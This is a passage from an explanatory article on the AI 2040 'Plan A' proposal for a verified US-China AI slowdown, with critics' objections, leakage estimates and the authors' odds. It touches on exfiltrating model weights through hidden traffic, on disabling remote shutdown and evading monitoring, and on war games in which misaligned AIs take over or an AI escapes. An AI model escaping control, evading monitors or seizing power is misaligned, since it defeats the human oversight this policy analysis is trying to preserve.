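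To protect the weights, the centre limits all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auctions the capacity. A thief who had the whole channel could copy out a one-terabyte model in about 12 days. A thief who had to hide the data inside other people's traffic, and could use only a thousandth of the channel, would need about 32 years. Alexander writes that theft over the network would take decades, which is plausible in the second case. Besides enforcing the cap, someone must therefore make sure that little of the traffic can carry hidden data.

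Larsen and his co-authors accept these difficulties because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Officials will have to decide which algorithms are too dangerous and how capable the next models may be. The only experts with up-to-date information now work for the companies those officials would regulate. If everyone could see the research, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes, and many more alignment researchers could work with the latest models. It would also be much harder for a company or government to train a secret loyalty into an AI that others rely on.

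An evaluator at METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for dangerous behaviour, draws on experience to support this on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a recent report on risks at leading AI companies, METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss all the evidence. Open research would have let outsiders follow up on things they hadn't known to ask about.

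Publication should also weaken the race between companies. Today, a company that discovers a profitable form of neuralese can keep the advantage for itself. Under Plan A, its competitors would see the work at once, so the company would have less reason to give up readable reasoning.

The METR evaluator writes that, under the deal, governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and America would lose much of its lead over China. The evaluator expects a more limited system built on outside audits. The authors also admit that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of whether their models misbehave, if they could not keep the results private.

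### What leaks under each level of secrecy

The paper also considers two systems that are more secretive. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site and release redacted reports, but can go home. Under algorithmic security, they have to stay inside and can tell the outside world almost nothing. One author estimated, for each system, how much progress would reach covert projects and how much safety-relevant information would reach the public.

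| System | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information made public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from more training compute. A covert project can't copy the compute, but it gets the benefit of that compute if it steals the finished weights. Under total research transparency, the total is therefore half of 67 plus half of 10, or 38.5, published as 38. Under filtered transparency, it is half of 47 plus half of 1, or 24. Under algorithmic security, it is half of 14 plus half of 0.1, or about 7.

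The published version of this estimate labels the algorithm figures as the share "defended". This must be a mistake, because the totals are correct only if the figures are the share leaked, which is how the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* labels them. If they were the share defended, locking researchers inside a data centre would leak 43 percent of progress, twice as much as publishing almost everything.

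Full publication raises leakage by 14 percentage points compared with the filtered system, but it more than doubles the safety information the public gets. That looks like a good trade if the numbers are about right. The paper describes the leakage figures as very rough and says the people who made them aren't security experts. The figures also weight all algorithms equally, although a single discovery could matter more than everything else that leaks.

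### Could publication spread a dangerous discovery?

One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement worries that researchers might find and publish a learning method so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case inspecting large data centres wouldn't help. The critic would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and punish them for spreading it, as the United States has done with military radar. Under the critic's proposal, China and the United States would also place officials in each other's laboratories.

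Plan A's proponents respond that keeping algorithms secret from spies is extremely difficult, so it is safer to stop people from developing the dangerous ones. Plan A would regulate algorithmic progress directly and steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy or that work only at large scale, such as huge collections of training tasks. According to a reply in the discussion, restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to assess risks, though the plan's proponents are open to stricter rules if there is political support for them. Another participant points out that under the critic's system both governments would know the dangerous method, and either could use it in secret.

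This is a good answer to the proposal for secrecy, but it puts a heavy burden on regulators. Romeo Dean, one of Larsen's co-authors, reportedly conceded on a podcast that regulation has to be the main way of slowing algorithmic progress. Publication may encourage discovery, because many researchers want credit. Another participant in the discussion imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Its model seems slightly smarter, other companies copy the method, and an overworked American agency takes months to decide whether anything is wrong. The participant doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

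In the AI Futures Project post, Larsen lists as an open problem how much software progress would slow if governments limited only large experiments. If it would slow too little, he suggests another method, such as limiting total compute. Someone could also use a published technique to improve open-weight models, which anyone can already download. A participant raised this in the discussion but didn't get a direct answer. New rules for data centres wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

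### Would monitoring AI mean monitoring everyone?

Several critics have called Plan A's chip rules a global surveillance system. Kokotajlo answers that research is separate from serving customers. He says the public should see how companies train their models, but people's conversations with chatbots should stay private.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sorts the use of AI into three levels of risk. AIs that do AI research would stay inside the research data centres under special controls. AIs that help build robots or chips, or work on subjects such as engineered pandemics, would run elsewhere. Their operators would have to log what they do, and guards would carry the logs to safety researchers. Everything else would count as lower risk, including ordinary chat and most medical, legal and business use. Companies could offer these customers zero data retention, which means keeping no record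 of their exchanges. The models would still refuse some requests, and automatic filters would check for misuse.

However, only models behind the frontier would be allowed to run with true zero data retention. Safety researchers would receive some lower-risk conversations from frontier models, so people who want the best available model would have less privacy than people who accept an older one.

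Alexander argues that the chip rules would barely affect ordinary people. He compares them with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. He also points out that some AI companies already read suspicious conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company's leaders decided against it. By his account, the Trump administration introduced several chip controls in January 2026, including identity checks on buyers, without a comparable outcry.

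The comparison works well for factories and large data centres, but less well for scientists in the higher-risk fields, whose use of AI would leave a record for others to read. One of the scenario's authors, however, rules out spying on AI researchers to stop algorithms from leaking, even though he accepts that this raises the risk from covert projects.

Alexander concedes that people would also lose freedom in another way, because after 2030 companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which people can run without anyone's permission. The authors hope that published algorithms would make up for this by letting many companies build equally good models. They predict that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten expresses less confidence, because a government could ban open weights without requiring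 algorithms to be published.

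## What would hold the deal together, and what could break it

Inspectors can show each government what the other is doing, but each still needs its own reason to sign the deal and stay in it. Larsen and his co-authors want a deal among all the major powers, Axios reported. It would begin with the United States and China, and both would have to want it at the same time.

Astral Codex Ten argues that China has a simple motive to sign, because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. Kokotajlo was less sure in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and expect to win in the long run. If so, they have little reason to sign. They might change their minds if incidents made them afraid of AI itself, or if they decided that America's advantage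 in compute would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived.

The United States is ahead, so it needs a different reason to want a deal. Kokotajlo warns that American companies might lose control of what they build, that a president or chief executive who commanded a superintelligence could end American democracy, and that other countries might go to war rather than wait to be overpowered. He thinks any one of these risks should be enough. But when asked which country was less likely to want a deal, he tentatively picked the United States, because the country in the lead tends to think things are going fine.

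This makes a deal hard to time, because Beijing wants one more as it becomes more certain that it is losing, while Washington becomes more confident and sees less reason to agree. Fear of the AI itself, or of a war, could lead both to accept a deal.

Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on terms. Friedman argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to make Washington reject the deal. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. He adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under Party control to inspections that expose military research.

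Kokotajlo answers that America would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, and that negotiators could adjust the terms until both sides accepted them. But in the scenario, the lead in compute shrinks from tenfold before the deal to less than twofold by 2040, as the American share of the world's compute falls from 80 to 35 percent and China's rises from 8 to 20 percent. Friedman's point is that there may be no version of the deal that both governments prefer to racing, in which case bargaining would not help.

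Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it, because an offer is more believable from a country that has already made some sacrifices. One possible rule would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent. He expects China to catch up only a little, since much of its progress comes from copying American work.

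He also thinks chip smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted. If Beijing doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding any. So he would either enforce America's export controls properly or repeal them.

### Making the chips easy to destroy

Plan A lets both countries keep adding chips, so if the deal collapsed they would resume racing with far more compute than they had when they signed. This extra compute, the "dry tinder", would make the new race faster and more dangerous. The proposed remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let each country destroy the other's newer data centres. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an older idea in which countries threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. Plan A adds that each country would agree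 to make its own data centres easy targets.

The first method is remote shutdown, which Plan A's verification rules already include. Chips in the new data centres would need regular coded messages from the rival government to keep working.

Someone might find a way around these controls, so the plan adds a cruder safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, China would move to seize the American sites, and the staff would wreck the chips before Chinese troops could take them. The same would happen to the Chinese sites in Canada. Each country would then fall back on a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage". The two countries would have agreed on these stocks in advance, roughly matching the balance before the deal. One author suggests that the stocks could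 also include models built with large safety taxes, and chips that can run only those models, so that the safer AI survives.

The sites are close to the rival so that their owner couldn't defend them but could still destroy them as it withdrew. If they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, one might keep its chips, or neither might think it worthwhile to destroy the other's. Putting the sites on home soil would be worse. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese missile strike on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which could easily lead to a world war.

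Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to this. Mowshowitz quotes a sceptic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work. If a host refused, Kokotajlo would look for another country. He thinks hosts would gain influence because they too could destroy the sites. That also means more governments could bring the system down.

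Friedman's more basic worry is that these data centres would be exposed on purpose, whereas a country can hide nuclear submarines so that they survive a first strike. In a crisis or a false alarm, each government might feel it had to act before it lost its chance.

### What happens if nobody destroys them

Tom Davidson raised the dry tinder problem with the team before publication and later set out his objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100 times in total, and then more slowly, by about another 100 times by 2040.

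Davidson uses the team's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With a hundred times more compute in 2033 than in 2030, an explosion would be about 25 times faster. By 2040, with 10,000 times more compute than in 2030, it would be about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

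These durations come from applying a rule of thumb across a ten-thousandfold change in compute, so nobody should take them literally. But the problem remains under milder assumptions. At the low end of Larsen's range, each tenfold change in research compute has a 3.5-fold effect, and the explosion would still take only about a month in 2033 and two to three days in 2040.

Algorithms would accumulate too, as companies published methods that the governments had banned, and a country that left the deal could start using them at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. A government that feared someone else was about to start one would be tempted to go first.

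How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Davidson accepts that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could not be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

Destroying the chips would solve the problem only if it happened quickly, and an intelligence explosion that lasts days leaves very little time. A country that broke the deal could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. It could secretly disable the remote shutdown, or copy its new model elsewhere before the data centre was destroyed. A third power would make enforcement harder. If only China could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

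Davidson worries most that a government would be able to destroy the other side's chips but decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation, but under this deal the country enforcing the rules would expect it. If the United States broke the rules and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own. It would also lose its chip factories and robots, which the plan exposes to attack because a country that kept them could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, these would make up most of the physical economy.

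China would have another reason to hesitate, because the American advantage in compute would grow from less than twofold back to tenfold if the cold storage were all that survived. This would also make a threat to end the deal more believable from Washington than from Beijing.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but people would be trusting AI with an act of war while still using the slowdown to learn whether they could trust it.

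Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge, and he wants them to be, because otherwise governments might destroy each other's compute over a tariff. He expects them to destroy compute only to stop something they fear even more, and to use ordinary diplomatic pressure for everything else. He admits this might fail. A new American president might accept a company's argument that it could now build superintelligence safely. Other countries might have doubts but not be frightened enough to wreck their economies, and America would go ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's race, because scientists would have had years to prepare and to criticise the company's argument. This is a fair answer if the company is probably right and the doubts are mild. It is less convincing for a sudden breach, when leaders might have only days to judge the danger.

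### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, countries would need time to build the chips before they could use them.

Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with it, though he prefers Plan A. A government can't make people forget an algorithm the way it can switch off a data centre. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to go wrong than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra compute also makes it easier to use safer methods that are less efficient. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute, a world that was still building chips could supply it within a year or two, while a world with a fixed supply would have to slow down tenfold.

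Davidson concedes that progress through compute is probably safer while the deal lasts, and he isn't sure which plan is better overall. He would start by limiting chips because governments could always build more later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. But his version also closes off options, since covert projects would keep any algorithm that leaked. Larsen has said he would like someone to write a full scenario for a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, which he thinks would be easier to enforce.

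### Who decides that someone has gone too far

Destruction is supposed to be the last resort, but Plan A has few rules for what happens before it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, discusses an example set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides.

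The critic thinks this leaves out the main purpose of an international agreement. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has procedures for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way. Without something similar, two governments that could ruin each other's economies would have to improvise every time they disagreed. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Such procedures may also be hard to set up, because China would resist a vote it expected America's allies to win, and with only two members there would be nobody to break a tie.

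It would also be hard to tell when someone had broken the deal. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other has radar, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a training run that experts disagree about. A government could therefore doubt that its rival would respond to a real breach, and also fear that it would trigger the destruction for some other reason. China might do so because its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, or an unstable American president might do so on impulse.

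The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. The American lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising country may not believe that the AI gap threatens its survival, even if it does.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and had deliberately kept the plan loose. The author said research transparency and mutually assured compute destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute, and that the team would welcome a better procedure. The author granted that the case for China signing would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see the danger of being a few months behind, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. The critic accepted the point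 about China but still objected to the loose procedure, because leaders would notice the missing rules before they signed.

Kokotajlo made a similar case for muddling through under his own name in the 80,000 Hours interview. He hopes the arguments would gradually turn into a formal process run by technical experts. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the early years, followed by a breakdown of the deal. A dispute procedure would help more with a breakdown than with a mistaken approval, since two governments can follow every rule and still be wrong about the same AI. Friedman's gentler alternative would begin with narrow obligations, third-party dispute resolution and notice periods for leaving. It would be easier to sign, but it wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion that began before the two sides had agreed on anything stronger.

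### The authors' odds

One author estimated about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. This number is a judgement, since no experiment could measure it. Alexander points to the arms control precedents of the START treaties, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

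If the risk were the same every year, a 50 percent chance of failure over ten years would mean about 7 percent a year. The deal would have roughly a one in five chance of failing within three years and a seven in eight chance within thirty, which helps explain Larsen's doubts about a very long halt. As both countries' economies came to depend on the new data centres, they would lose more by leaving, so the yearly risk might fall, but the damage from a collapse would grow.

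Another author puts the risk from covert projects at about 20 percent. They consider a breakdown of the deal the bigger danger because it is much more likely, though they think it would end slightly better than a successful covert project. The author gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A as well as they do in the scenario. That estimate falls to 50 percent for a crude ten-year slowdown, with harsh limits on compute and no exceptions for safety research, and to 20 percent for no slowdown.

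Lifland is much less hopeful about Plan A. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives Lifland's estimates for each strategy if the United States tried it from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds five authors, including Larsen, gave for each strategy actually happening.

| Strategy | Years from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
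|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan A: verified slowdown | about 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's AI projects | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: race | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The 95 percent figure applies only if events go as they do in the story, whereas Lifland's 42 percent covers the many ways governments might carry out the plan, including badly. He has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. 80,000 Hours gives slightly higher odds, 5 to 20 percent, that Plan A "or something like it" happens. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A, and compares that risk to playing Russian roulette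 with everyone.

The team has also run about a hundred war games, roughly ten of which began with both governments wanting something like Plan A. Those games went better on average, but some still ended badly. In about two of them, the players limited compute without finding out how companies were using it. Safety research made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. A few games can't establish how often real governments would fail, but they show that a deal can hold for years and achieve very little if safety researchers can't use the AIs.

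### What the two governments have done so far

Trump has said that he and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence*. The warning in the Party journal *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion is some evidence against Kokotajlo's guess in July that Chinese leaders weren't very worried about losing control of AI, but it isn't a negotiating position. A text from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI safety should be an important topic in future high-level talks with the United States, since no country can manage some of the risks alone.

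All of this is about what the two countries should discuss. Plan A would begin with both countries publicly declaring their chips, inspecting each other and halting all new training runs. Neither government has announced any of these steps, and a promise between two presidents would be a weak basis for them. Friedman points out that private companies own the American data centres, that Congress controls the money, and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

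Kokotajlo thinks politics could change quickly. The Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models, over fears that users could get around its safeguards. He also thinks the two governments needn't wait for better monitoring equipment. They could send people to each other's data centres tomorrow to check by touch that the chips were cold. The data centres would earn nothing while they were off, and he estimates that a crash programme would need 6 to 18 months to get new, monitored ones working. In his war games, the two countries quite often agree to a shutdown this drastic, usually after an AI has escaped.
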